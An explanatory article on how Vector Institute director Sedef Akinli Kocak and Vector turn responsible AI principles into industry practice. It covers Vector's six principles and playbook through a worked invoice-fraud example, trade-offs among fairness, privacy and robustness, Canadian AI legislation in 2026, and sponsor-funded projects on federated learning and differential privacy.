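# Sedef Akinli Kocak on moving responsible AI principles into industry practice

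## Sedef Akinli Kocak's work and public statements

Sedef Akinli Kocak is Director of Applied AI Projects at the Vector Institute, a non-profit AI research institute in Toronto. She began as a researcher on the sustainability of software. At Vector she has mostly helped companies adopt AI, first through joint projects, then through training, and now through projects again. In interviews she argues that companies should build responsibility in from the start.

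The Vector Institute opened in 2017. The governments of Canada and Ontario fund it along with corporate "industry sponsors", which also take part in its projects, training and recruitment. Vector counted 962 researchers in its community in its 2024–25 annual report, including 649 graduate students.

Responsible AI, also called trustworthy AI, means building and using AI so that it is safe and fair, protects privacy, can be challenged, and has someone clearly responsible for it. The subject became pressing for many companies with language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Large language models (LLMs) power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company can offer its customers such a chatbot within days, but the chatbot will sometimes present a false statement as fact, an error researchers call a hallucination.

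Many organizations have published principles for responsible AI that are hard to dispute but also hard to apply. For example, a bank might buy a chatbot from a supplier that built it on a third company's language model, and the chatbot might quote a customer the wrong mortgage penalty. Everyone involved may sincerely accept the principle "be accountable", but they still have to settle who repays the customer, who was responsible for testing such answers before launch, what error rate is tolerable, and who may switch the chatbot off outside business hours. Principles can also conflict. The bank needs a record of the conversation to trace the mistake, but should delete that record to protect the customer's privacy. Somebody has to make these decisions and fund them. Akinli Kocak's record therefore matters to the extent that it addresses such decisions.

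### Career

She earned her doctorate at the Data Science Lab of Toronto Metropolitan University, which was still Ryerson University when she started publishing. Her research included models that predict how much energy a software system will use, according to the Behind the Growth podcast episode *Sedef Akinli Kocak on The Transformative Power of AI in Sustainability*.

Her first job at Vector was "Senior Project Manager & Technical Translator". TRAI's *Sedef Akinli Kocak*, a biography for the 2024 Türkiye AI summit, lists projects she led there with groups of companies on natural language processing (getting computers to handle text), computer vision (the same for images) and privacy-enhancing technologies (methods for learning from data while limiting what is revealed about the people in it). By the 2023 summit, TRAI was introducing her as Director of Professional Development, in charge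 of programs that teach AI skills to working people.

Most articles still use that outdated title. As of December 2026, the Vector Institute lists her as Director of Applied AI Projects in its Industry Innovation group. Her title seems to have changed after late 2025, when she still appeared in print under the old one.

She has also taught data science part-time at her old university and co-organized a 2024 workshop on responsible language models. Another 2024 summit biography, CleanAI's *Sedef Kocak*, lists an adjunct professorship in the Trustworthy AI Lab at Ontario Tech University.

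### What she has said

Her public record is short, and much of it consists of other people's write-ups. It includes two articles that quote her a few sentences at a time, one long interview, one podcast episode with accompanying notes, some press-release quotations, and research papers with many co-authors, but no essay of her own on responsible AI. She was on the program of the Türkiye AI summits in 2023 and 2024 and the CleanAI summit in 2024, but the organizers' pages include only her biography, not the text of a talk. She also moderated a panel at a climate summit in Istanbul in November 2024. Vector Institute's *Global AI Alliance for Climate Action funding announcement* (2025) includes the panelists' views but not hers.

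The two articles, *The Ethical Advantage* and *The Vector Effect*, come from Toronto Global, which exists to promote investment in the Toronto region. Its writers therefore had an incentive to choose confident statements and no incentive to question them. Neither article is dated. *The Ethical Advantage* mentions an October 2025 conference and government strategies due in 2026, which places it in late 2025. *The Vector Effect* refers to events of 2025. *The Ethical Advantage* also describes the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as central to Canada's regulatory effort, although that bill had lapsed in January 2025.

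In *The Ethical Advantage*, Akinli Kocak predicts that AI will be everywhere within a few years and wants to make sure that "wherever it's used, it can be trusted". Presumably she means that AI should deserve trust, since people often trust systems that don't, such as a fluent chatbot that gives wrong answers. That leaves open who would check and against what standard. "Wherever" includes both spam filters and AI that reads cancer scans, which call for different amounts of testing.

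The long interview, also undated, appeared on the Eczacıbaşı Life Blog, whose publisher, a Turkish business group, is the founding sponsor of one of her partner organizations. In it she speaks well of a draft Turkish AI law that takes a risk-based approach aligned with the European Union's AI Act, with heavier duties for riskier uses. So she probably does not want one standard for everything, but she does not say where she would draw the lines.

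The phrase closest to the theme of principles and practice comes from *The Vector Effect*. Canada's early national AI strategy, she says, gave the country a reputation for responsible AI, and the task now is to work on transparency, bias and public trust and to help organizations "operationalize ethics from day one". To operationalize something is to turn it into steps that one person can carry out and another can check. Her claim is partly about timing, and the timing is sound for a plain engineering reason: a team that decides in its first week to store no customer names has an easy job, while a team that decides a year later has to rebuild the database. Which steps she has in mind, the quotation leaves blank. (Vector's own answer is a playbook built on six principles that it published in June 2023.)

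She went further with the Eczacıbaşı Life Blog, calling ethics "a core requirement, not an afterthought" that should guide the whole life of a system, with people continually asking whether the technology is fair, inclusive and human-centered. "Day one" should therefore not be read as meaning only the start, since a system's users and data keep changing after launch. She also wants professionals outside technology to learn where data comes from and what biases it may contain, so that they can ask the right questions, and she says the most effective AI solutions come from engineers working alongside lawyers, policy makers and sociologists. This is sensible, but it still leaves the bank in the mortgage example with nobody assigned to answer those questions.

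Her third theme is that collaboration is Canada's advantage. Both Toronto Global articles list her view of who is involved: researchers, start-ups, large companies, investors and government. In *The Ethical Advantage* she calls them "all aligned around shared goals". She does not specify the goals, and a sponsor that wants a product out by spring may not have the same goals as a regulator. She also credits Toronto with a "first-mover advantage" in building a complete ecosystem. In the same article, her Vector colleague Anna Matta concedes that the city "may not claim to be the first mover in applied AI", and André Côté, who directs a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, says that adoption has been slow because people fear the risks and there are no regulatory guardrails. As support, Akinli Kocak cites the number of hours of knowledge transfer to partners, which measures effort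 rather than results.

Her list of ingredients leaves out the people affected by AI. In the Turkish interview, though, she says that AI serving only corporate interests will have limited impact and that civil society should help set priorities. She may have said something similar to Toronto Global that the writers left out.

Her best evidence on collaboration comes from a smaller scheme. In April 2024 Vector and Be Node, an offshoot of the Turkish Informatics Foundation, launched an alliance to connect AI researchers with climate groups. In Vector Institute's *New global climate action initiative harnesses Canada’s AI expertise* (2024), she called the problems too complex for any single body. She later told the Eczacıbaşı Life Blog that the first year went unevenly. The partners chose three pilot projects; one moved quickly to a prototype while another waited for data, and the datasets were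 often fragmented or dirty. Researchers thought in terms of data and the climate groups in terms of field experience. She concluded that the project needed a "translator" between them and might have run better with one from the start. Her own first job at Vector was more or less that role. A company whose engineers and lawyers mean different things by "accountable" needs a translator for the same reason.

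Foreign partnerships are her fourth subject. She says in *The Ethical Advantage* that they must "build Canadian capabilities — not diminish them", and in *The Vector Effect* that they should strengthen talent, computing power and data sovereignty, which is a country's control over its own data. Hardly anyone would disagree, so the principle needs a way to tell good partnerships from bad ones. She proposes no test, though one could ask where the data is stored, who owns the finished model, or whether Canadian staff could keep it running if the partner left. Her own examples show why a test would help. SegMate, a Vector toolkit for analyzing satellite images that she singles out for praise, surely taught Canadian engineers something, but it depends on a model from the American company Meta. She likes it partly because it is open source, free for people in any country to use, which is generous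 but a little at odds with sovereignty.

### Sustainability as a set of questions

None of these statements contains a procedure. Her earlier research with others comes closer to providing one, though it covered software in general.

Akinli Kocak is one of the 13 signatories of *The Karlskrona manifesto for sustainability design* (Becker, Chitchyan, Duboc et al., 2014). This short declaration holds that software designers are responsible for the long-term consequences of what they design, including harm that is hard to quantify. It describes five dimensions of sustainability, of which the environment is only one. *Requirements Engineering for Sustainability* (Duboc, Penzenstadler et al., 2020), which Akinli Kocak co-wrote, lists five topics for each dimension and questions about them.

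| Dimension | What should last | Topics for questions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | People's health, education, skills and access to services | Health, lifelong learning, privacy, safety, agency |
| Social | Communities, their solidarity and their services | Sense of community, trust, inclusiveness and diversity, equity, participation and communication |
| Economic | Capital and added value | Value, customer relationships, supply chain, governance and processes, innovation |
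| Technical | Information, systems and infrastructure, able to adapt as conditions change | Maintainability, usability, adaptability, security, scalability |
| Environmental | Water, land, air, minerals and ecosystem services | Materials, pollution, energy, biodiversity and land use, transport |

The right-hand column includes privacy, safety, trust, equity and security. The framework was written with Airbnb and a procurement system in mind, but it already covered much of what people now call responsible AI.

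The manifesto also distinguishes three orders of effect. First-order effects come from making the software and from its physical existence, second-order effects from using it, and third-order effects from very many people using it for a long time. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Sustainability Awareness Framework for Software Engineering* (Betz, Penzenstadler and colleagues, 2024), which Akinli Kocak also co-wrote, calls them direct, enabling and structural.

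If a phone company installs a customer-service chatbot, the immediate effects are the electricity used to train and run the model, the supplier's bill, and the weeks staff spend preparing documents for it. The enabling effects begin when customers use it. A customer who works nights can sort out a bill at 3 a.m., while another may get a wrong answer about a cancellation fee and act on it. Call-center staff may get fewer easy questions and more angry customers.

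A rebound effect, where cheaper or easier use leads to more use and offsets the saving, can appear at this stage too. Suppose the company used to get 100,000 questions a month, each taking six minutes of staff time, or 10,000 hours in all. The chatbot settles 60% of them alone, so managers expect to need only 4,000 hours of staff time. But because asking is now free and instant, customers ask 200,000 questions a month, and the 40% that still reach a person take 8,000 hours. The company loses two thirds of the expected saving, and the chatbot uses twice the planned electricity.

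If most large companies do this for ten years, phone lines will close, and customers who have trouble typing will lose their way of contacting the company. Fewer people will start out in call centers, so fewer people inside the company will know the product well enough to notice when the chatbot is wrong. An accountability check at launch might catch the cancellation fee, but it would not catch these long-run effects.

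Akinli Kocak applies the scheme to AI herself. In notes on her podcast interview, mobileLIVE, the technology company behind the show, quotes her as saying that one has to look at all five dimensions and three orders of effect, including rebound. The summary from Behind the Growth is somewhat garbled. It lists "institutional" instead of "individual" among the dimensions and calls the power used to train a model a rebound effect, though it is a direct effect by the manifesto's definitions. It is impossible to tell whether she or the summarizer made these mistakes.

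Duboc and colleagues wrote interview sheets to turn the scheme into a working method. An interviewer asks the people behind a planned system the questions, notes each likely effect, and links the effects into chains of cause and consequence. The interviewer also follows up on first answers, for example by asking someone who says the system treats everybody the same whether everybody also ends up with a comparable outcome. People rarely think of long-run effects without prompting, so the interviewer asks them to imagine millions of people worldwide using the system for years. In this way, a vague duty to consider society can be put into practice through a meeting with an agenda and a written record.

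The evidence for it is modest. The 2020 evaluation, with four groups of computer science students, indicated that the questions work for different types of system and get people talking about effects, but it did not establish that they lead to better software. By 2024 the framework had been through 13 rounds of design and been tried by both companies and students. Betz and colleagues still warned that people normally notice such effects only in hindsight and that producing evidence of them is expensive. The manifesto also overlooks a conflict that matters for AI. Its signatories deny that sustainability competes with a system's other qualities, yet the bank with its conversation records has to give up some privacy or some traceability. The questions would reveal that conflict early, which is valuable, but the company would still decide for itself whether to drop the feature, add a safeguard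 or carry on as before.

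## Vector's six principles and the playbook for applying them

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and Vector's chief scientific advisor, warned in the New York Times about the misuse of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. That was awkward for an institute that exists partly to spread AI. The Vector Institute (2023) answered on 3 May that his cautions did not contradict its mission, and that ignoring the risks and pausing all AI research were both "unhelpful". It argued that the best guard against misuse was learning to deploy AI responsibly, and it urged governments and institutions to adopt principles for doing so. (Hardly anyone had proposed pausing all research. The best-known proposal, an open letter that March, asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.)

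Six weeks later, on 14 June, the Vector Institute (2023) published six principles for any organization to adopt or adapt. They build on the approach of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that had adopted five AI principles in 2019. Vector's principles cover much the same ground, with a separate one for privacy and security. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, had already compared several such lists, including the OECD's, and saw an emerging consensus, though a fragile one because each list used slightly different terms. On a later web page, *AI Policy, regulation, and thought leadership*, Vector says it "pioneered" its principles, which overstates how new they were. Vector names no individual author, so there is no basis for crediting Akinli Kocak with them.

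| Principle | Most definite commitment | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI should benefit humans and the planet | Refuse to develop harmful AI such as lethal autonomous weapons and manipulative methods of driving engagement | How much harm to jobs or competition is acceptable; where persuasion becomes manipulation |
| 2. AI should reflect democratic values | Comply with laws and regulations | Which safeguards are "appropriate" |
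| 3. AI must reflect people's privacy and security interests | None | How much protection suits the intended use |
| 4. AI should stay robust, secure and safe throughout its life | Keep assessing and managing risks | How often to assess, and what risk is tolerable |
| 5. Oversight should include responsible disclosure | People must be able to understand AI-based outcomes and challenge them | What to disclose, and who hears the challenge |
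| 6. Organizations should be accountable | None for companies; governments need to legislate | Who answers for what, and with what consequences |

The refusal of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision, comes closest to a rule that an outsider could check. But it doesn't change what most companies do, since they had no plans to build such weapons. The refusal of manipulation would affect far more companies, but only once somebody defines manipulation. Obeying the law was already compulsory. The wording also softens as the list goes on, since Vector is "committed" to the first three principles but only "recognizes" the substance of the last three.

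### The playbook, with an invented example

Vector Institute's *Principles in Action* is the playbook for turning these principles into product decisions. It is undated but cites company guides from 2024. Vector drew on its own interviews with users, academic papers, and advice from Google, IBM, Apple and Meta. The playbook has five stages, plus tips for after launch. Vector does not match the stages to the principles, though most of the matches are easy to infer.

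Take an invented case, in which a company is considering an AI tool that checks suppliers' invoices for fraud.

The company first decides whether to use AI at all. Vector wants it to confirm that a human need exists by listening to people, looking at data and watching what people do, and to interview prospective users about their concerns. It advises against AI where a simple rule will do the job, where the product must always be predictable, or where shipping fast is the priority. A simple rule can catch duplicate invoice numbers, so the company needs AI only for subtler fraud. This stage mostly serves principle one, and it also requires the company to know who is not its user and how the product will affect them. The users here are clerks in the accounts department, but the tool also affects suppliers, who never see it but are waiting to be paid.

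Next comes the question of how good is good enough. The team lists the ways the tool can be wrong, puts a cost on each, and compares the result with a baseline. Suppose it tries the tool on 1,000 past invoices, of which 20 are fraudulent. The tool flags 50, and 16 of those are fraudulent, so it misses 4 frauds and raises 34 false alarms. A missed fraud costs the company $2,000 and a false alarm costs $25 of a clerk's time:

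4 × $2,000 + 34 × $25 = $8,850

With no tool, all 20 frauds get through and cost $40,000. Accuracy alone would hide this benefit, because the tool classifies 96.2% of invoices correctly, while a tool that never flags anything scores 98%. Vector also tells teams to use several metrics that they can split by subgroup, and to make one person responsible for reporting them. The cost estimate supports principle four, on managing risk, and naming a responsible person is about the most concrete step in the playbook for principle six.

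When building a system, a company chooses whether to make a model or buy one, and then makes many choices about data. Vector asks for a data card (a document describing the dataset), proof that the company may legally use the data, a check for known biases, and fair pay for the people who label examples. These requests serve principles two and three. Vector is firm that a lack of good data does not excuse a company from its human rights obligations. It also asks how closely the data represents the people the system will deal with. If most of the training invoices came from large suppliers with standard accounting software, the model will treat even an honest invoice from a two-person printing shop as unusual.

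Testing shows whether that happened. The evidence Vector wants includes trials by people outside the development team, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and, where errors are serious, a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but staff cannot see its output. Vector also wants a fairness analysis that compares results between groups, which can reveal differences that an overall rate hides. In the invented case, the system raises false alarms on 3.5% of honest invoices overall (34 of 980), but the rate is 12.2% for small suppliers (24 of 196) and 1.3% for everyone else (10 of 784).

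To find this problem, a team needs both the playbook's instruction to identify the people a product affects besides its users and its instruction to split the metrics by subgroup. The playbook's term is "user subgroups", and a team that took this literally would compare one group of clerks with another and find nothing wrong.

The choice of fairness metric can also hide the problem. Suppose 15 of the 20 frauds came from small suppliers or people posing as them.

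| | Small suppliers | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest invoices | 196 | 784 |
| Fraudulent invoices | 15 | 5 |
| Frauds caught | 12 (80%) | 4 (80%) |
| False alarms | 24 (12.2%) | 10 (1.3%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12 of 36 (33%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

Vector suggests both predictive parity and equalized odds as fairness metrics. Predictive parity uses the bottom row, where the tool appears to favor small suppliers slightly. Equalized odds uses the two rows above it, where the tool fails badly. The playbook gives no advice on which metric should take priority.

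The cost estimate helps small suppliers even less. Of their 175 unflagged invoices, 3 are fraudulent. Flagging all 175 would cost $4,300 in extra false alarms and save $6,000 in fraud, so a company that minimized its own losses would hold every invoice from small suppliers. The $25 per false alarm covers the clerk's time but not the harm to a printing shop that is paid three weeks late. Vector notes that the remedy for poor output may be a change in design instead of a better model. Here, a clerk could check small suppliers' flagged invoices the same day, before the flag delays any payment.

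Vector recommends launching the tool first with a small, diverse group of volunteers, and only once it has met the targets the team set earlier. Users should learn that the product contains AI, what it does badly and how to override it, and published documentation should give its performance for different groups. These steps apply principle five but leave a gap, because most of the advice concerns users, while Vector promises in that principle that people can challenge outcomes. A supplier, for example, needs to know that a machine flagged the invoice and whom to call about it. After launch, the team compares live data with the training data, sets thresholds that trigger action, and keeps someone responsible for monitoring, as principle four requires.

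Most of the important questions in this example come up before launch, which fits Akinli Kocak's call to build ethics in from the start. But one part of the playbook is in tension with the principles. Vector suggests time spent in an app and next-day return visits as indirect signs that users are happy. An app that manipulates people into staying, which principle one rules out, would score well on both.

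### When the principles conflict

In *Operationalizing Trustworthy AI in Industry*, a July 2026 conference talk, Jesse Cresswell of Layer 6, TD Bank's AI lab in Toronto, said that companies often treat trustworthiness as a checklist of independent constraints. Cresswell objects that the items interfere with one another. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) examined fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of a model's uncertainty, and found published examples of conflict within each of the ten pairs.

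Differential privacy, one of the privacy methods that Vector suggests, is a good illustration. It guarantees that a trained model comes out almost the same whether or not any one record was in the data. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results. A training method M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Ordinary training nudges the model after looking at examples, and an example that the model gets badly wrong produces a bigger nudge. The usual private method caps the size of each example's nudge and then adds random noise. Say the cap is 1, a typical invoice produces a nudge of 0.5, and an unusual one from a small supplier produces a nudge of 4. Without the cap, the unusual invoice has eight times the influence of the typical one. With it, the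 ratio falls to two. The model therefore learns less from exactly the suppliers it already misjudges.

Fairness can harm privacy in turn. To find out whether the tool flags immigrant-owned businesses more often, the company would have to record where the owners were born. Robustness can also harm privacy. Vector recommends training models to withstand adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to fool the system. Cresswell cites a test of six such defenses, all of which made it easier for an attacker to work out whether a given record was in the training data.

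Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions, so his survey cannot show how often these methods help one another. Still, his objection applies to the playbook, which presents privacy methods, robustness and explainability as separate tips and doesn't warn about side effects. Vector acknowledges that conflicts exist, calling the optimally responsible model a "fallacy" and describing development as a constant balance of trade-offs, but the playbook gives no procedure for making those trade-offs.

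Cresswell offers a procedure for handling conflicts between aspects of trust. Before development, the team works with the people affected to rank the aspects by importance. It chooses a metric for each, looks up known conflicts, and estimates how likely and how serious they are. After a change meant to improve one aspect, the team measures all the others and uses the ranking to settle any conflict. If the invoice company had ranked prompt payment of honest suppliers near the top before it saw any numbers, it would have found it harder to hold all their invoices for a net saving of $1,700.

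A ranking is crude because it doesn't establish how many late payments are as bad as one missed fraud. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) adds six conditions, borrowed from medical ethics, that any trade-off between principles must meet. In the original medical version, one condition is that no morally better alternative is available. Holding the payments would fail this condition because same-day checking is a better alternative.

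### Whether unenforced principles change anything

Vector will not penalize a company that ignores this advice. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published AI principles and doubted that the principles would achieve much. He compared AI with medicine, where ethical principles do shape conduct. Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health. They also have centuries of professional norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and malpractice law and licensing boards to punish negligence. AI developers have none of these to a comparable degree, and their employers' main duty is to shareholders.

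Mittelstadt's evidence comes mostly from outside AI. One study found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis across professions found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior, and that codes worked only when organizations built them into their culture and enforced them. He adds that signing up costs a company nothing and can improve its reputation. Vector is somewhat open to this criticism, since it tells organizations that embracing the principles will "signal their commitment".

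Two papers that defend principles pair them with some further mechanism. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) accepts that principles are not sufficient and defends them only as part of a workable framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, before launch, internal auditors use a company's declared principles as their standard and look for ways a system could fail each one. The playbook provides part of such a mechanism, the method that Mittelstadt found missing, but it contains no results from companies that have used it and does not give anyone the power to stop a launch.

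*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 AI companies on eight promises they had made to the US government. The best scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%, so some companies do much of what they promised without the threat of a penalty, while others do very little. Early signatories tended to score higher, but they may have signed early because they were already doing these things, so their scores don't show that the pledges changed their behavior. The study recommends clear definitions and public verification.

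The playbook's items are easier to check than a principle like "organizations should be accountable", which no one could score a company on. They include whether a named person reports the metrics and whether the company has published its false-alarm rates by type of supplier. A large customer could already write both into a contract, which would give the playbook some force without new legislation.

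### Canadian law in late 2026

Principle six states that legislation is necessary. When Vector published it, Canada's Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act was part of Bill C-27, which the government had introduced in June 2022, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. A House of Commons committee was still going through the bill clause by clause when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended the bill's progress, according to Mondaq (2025).

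Nothing equivalent has replaced it. The government has turned to narrower bills, including Bill C-34 of 10 June 2026, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots, as Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. AI safety advocate Wyatt Tessari L'Allié said the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on the details. The details are still undecided. Law professor Michael Geist told the Canadian Heritage committee, which was still holding hearings at the start of December, that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations, as he describes in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026).

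Bill C-36, a privacy bill from 15 June 2026, contains no standalone AI statute, the law firm Gowling WLG notes, but it covers automated decisions and allows fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, for certain offences. Another firm, Smart & Biggar, lists transparency duties and a right to seek human review of such decisions, which is close to what Vector promises in principle five. The bill reached second reading in the House of Commons, according to the Parliament of Canada's record of *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), and privacy reform was still under debate in late October, when Geist (2026) reviewed the digital bills in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*. Even if the bill passes soon, its rules on surveillance pricing, where a seller uses personal data to set individual prices, will probably not take effect before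 2028, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026).

For now, companies in Canada work under a patchwork of rules. Agent Liability (2026), a guide for businesses that operate AI systems, lists the federal private-sector privacy law (PIPEDA); Quebec's Law 25, which has the country's most demanding rules on automated decisions; guidance from the federal banking regulator and Health Canada; and a directive that applies only to the federal government's own systems. General law on human rights, contracts and consumer protection also applies to AI.

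The printing shop with the delayed invoice gets little help from any of this. Privacy law protects information about people, so an incorporated business probably could not use C-36 to demand that a human review the flag. C-34 covers chatbots and social media. The shop's best protection is the payment deadline in its contract.

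## Training and applied projects with large companies

Vector can't enforce its principles, so it influences large companies mostly through the people they send to its projects and courses, and Akinli Kocak has run both.

### What sponsors pay for

The Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) lists 9 platinum sponsors (five big banks, Google, Loblaw, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters), 18 gold, 2 silver and 19 bronze. The bronze sponsors, many of them start-ups, may pay nothing. Balakrishnan (2022), in *The Vector Institute at five*, an article in the business publication The Logic, reports that since 2018 they have given services such as technical presentations instead of money.

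According to Balakrishnan's figures, 24 founding sponsors renewed in 2022 for five years, for about $40 million in total. That averages roughly $330,000 a year each, though the tiers presumably differ a lot. For comparison, Vector co-founder Brendan Frey told a group of bankers in 2016 that one of his recent doctoral students was earning a million dollars a year at Google. In the year to March 2022, companies contributed $9.7 million of Vector's $33.6 million in revenue, while Ontario and the federal government contributed $20.7 million.

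Sponsors get places in projects and training, private advice from researchers, help with hiring, and a chance to experiment on Vector's computers before buying their own. Vector told Balakrishnan that it keeps any intellectual property created there.

This arrangement affects how Vector judges its own staff. Vector Institute's *Senior Project Manager*, an advertisement for a job close to Akinli Kocak's first one, lists sponsor growth, retention and feedback as the measures of success. The manager also collects success stories for marketing. An organization that lives partly on sponsorship has to care about these things, but they give a project manager little reason to tell a sponsor that its system isn't ready.

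### How a project runs

According to the advertisement, the manager first works with sponsors to develop a project idea around a technical theme, then recruits participants and writes a plan. The manager and participants agree on milestones, measures of success, and the risks and how to reduce them.

The computer vision project is one of those that TRAI credits Akinli Kocak with leading. It lasted ten months and involved 15 people from Vector and 14 from sponsors, including RBC, Scotiabank, the car-parts maker Linamar and the engineering company Thales, according to Vector Institute's *Computer Vision* (2022). Akinli Kocak was one of seven people on Vector's project team. The participants formed three working groups and chose five problems that reflected the companies' needs. They met weekly to assign tasks and solve problems, and some meetings included guest talks or a reading group. Vector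 supplied the computing power.

One group tried to find defective parts in photographs. Factories have many pictures of good parts but few of bad ones, and nobody can list every possible defect in advance, so the group trained its models only on good parts. It used autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the image from them. An autoencoder trained this way reconstructs a scratch badly, so the pixels where the reconstruction differs most from the photograph mark the likely defect.

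The group tested four types of autoencoder on a public collection of 5,354 images covering 15 object categories and 70 defect types. The score can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen defective pixel has a larger redrawing error than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50%. All four scored moderately well, and the three more elaborate ones beat the plain one.

An engineer can use the score to choose a method, but a manager can't use it to decide whether to reassign the human inspectors, because it summarizes performance over every possible alarm threshold and a factory has to pick one. If 10 parts in 1,000 are defective, one threshold might catch 9 of them while also rejecting 50 good parts. That might be fine for a cup holder but unacceptable for a brake, where the missed defect matters most. Linamar would also have to repeat the test on its own parts.

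Another group worked on gallbladder surgery, where cutting in the wrong place can badly injure the patient. A clinical partner marked the "no-go zones" on surgical images, and the group trained models to outline them, aiming to guide surgeons in real time.

Participants finished with code, tools and practice, and the sponsors were responsible for turning these into a product. Vector Institute's *Computer Vision Technical Report details insights from industry-academic collaborative project* (2022) says that Linamar's work "paved the path" for automated defect detection and that Thales worked on obstacle detection similar to what its autonomous trains need, but neither statement means that a system was in use.

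A bootcamp is a shorter version of the same thing. For the 2025 bootcamp on federated learning, a privacy method, Vector Institute's *Federated Learning Bootcamp* lists an information session in January, a two-day technical lab in March and three days of building in April. Participants worked on use cases that Vector had prepared. In May they presented their prototypes, but only to sponsors, Vector researchers and invited health partners, according to Vector Institute's *Showcase Day*. The restricted audience may let companies speak more frankly, but it also keeps other firms from learning which prototypes failed.

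Hitachi Rail attended a different bootcamp, on deploying models. Its team trained models to spot unusual sensor readings, using public data similar to the company's own, and practised running them in the cloud. In the Vector Institute's 2024–25 annual report, Hitachi Rail's Walter Kinio praises the chance to experiment in a "risk-free environment". The environment was risk-free because no train depended on the result, so the team did not have to decide what happens when a model misses a cracked rail, or who may overrule the model.

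### Privacy as a technique

Vector's privacy training covers specific methods, although its privacy principle makes no specific commitment. Gormely (2021), in *Vector researchers help institutions ensure privacy and confidentiality when sharing ML models*, described plans for a three-day bootcamp at which companies, hospitals and public bodies would build basic prototypes. The methods on offer included federated learning, which addresses the common problem of hospitals that could train a better model together but are unwilling to share patient records.

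It works like this:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back only the changes to the model's numbers, called an update. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and changes the shared model accordingly.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough.

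Take a single number in the model. A hospital with 100 records wants to raise it by 0.2, and another with 300 records wants to raise it by 0.6. The server raises it by

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5

A plain average would be 0.4. Weighting by records gives every record equal influence, but it also gives the larger hospital three quarters of the total weight. If the smaller hospital uses older scanners, the shared model may work poorly there.

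A.I. VALI, a Toronto start-up whose software looks for signs of cancer during endoscopies, learned about federated learning at Vector's privacy bootcamp. *How AI Vali helps clinicians improve patient care through Vector's FastLane program* (Woods, 2023) specifies the "horizontal" form, in which each site holds the same kind of data about different people. The company then explained the idea to two hospitals, and both agreed to join its trial. This result is more concrete than those in most of Vector's success stories.

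But co-founder Azar Azad told Woods that she has to convince hospitals that AI comes "without any risk to your data confidentiality", and federated learning alone can't guarantee that. For example, a hospital might train a very simple model on one patient, who is 70 years old and has a 2 cm growth. Each number in the model changes by the learning rate times the model's error times the patient's corresponding value. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an error of 0.5, the number for age changes by 0.35, the number for the growth by 0.01, and the model's baseline by 0.005. Anyone who sees the update can divide 0.35 by 0.005 to get the patient's age, and 0.01 by 0.005 to get the size of the growth.

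With hundreds of patients, the update blends their records together and this trick no longer works. An attacker may still be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which would reveal that the person has cancer if every patient in the data does.

The usual defense is differential privacy, but the random noise it adds costs accuracy. Suppose both hospitals add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise in the weighted average is then

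√((0.25 × 0.2)² + (0.75 × 0.2)²) ≈ 0.16

so about a third of the time, the server's answer will fall outside the range from 0.34 to 0.66, when the right answer is 0.5. With 100 hospitals of equal size, the noise in the average would shrink to 0.02. Privacy of this kind is therefore cheap in a crowd and expensive for two hospitals, which is how many Woods mentions.

Differential privacy makes answers imprecise, but the team can at least calculate the size of the error, as Vector researcher Xi He explains in Vector Institute's *How Vector Researcher Xi He uses differential privacy to help keep data*. The loss of accuracy may also shrink. Gautam Kamath, another Vector researcher, works on methods that train partly on non-sensitive data, which makes private models considerably more useful, according to a talk announcement from the University of Guelph.

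The 2021 bootcamp also covered homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up the encrypted updates without being able to read any one hospital's. This needs little or no noise but much more computing, and the finished model can still reveal something about the people in the data. Woods doesn't mention noise or encryption in A.I. VALI's system.

An engineer can turn "respect privacy" into a quantitative procedure, but people still have to decide how much noise a cancer detector can tolerate, who runs the server, and whether to ask the patients. These decisions may partly explain why companies hesitate. More than four years after the 2021 bootcamp, the Vector Institute (2026) acknowledged in an advertisement for a business leaders' seminar that industry adoption of privacy-enhancing technologies "remains slow".

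### What the hours measure

Vector publishes annual figures for its work with industry.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 32 | More than 30 |
| Projects | 14 new collaborations | 17 collaborative projects |
| People trained | More than 5,300 | 5,343 |
| Hours of knowledge transfer | More than 50,000 | 94,000 |
| Who received those hours | "Industry sponsors" | "Industry partners" |

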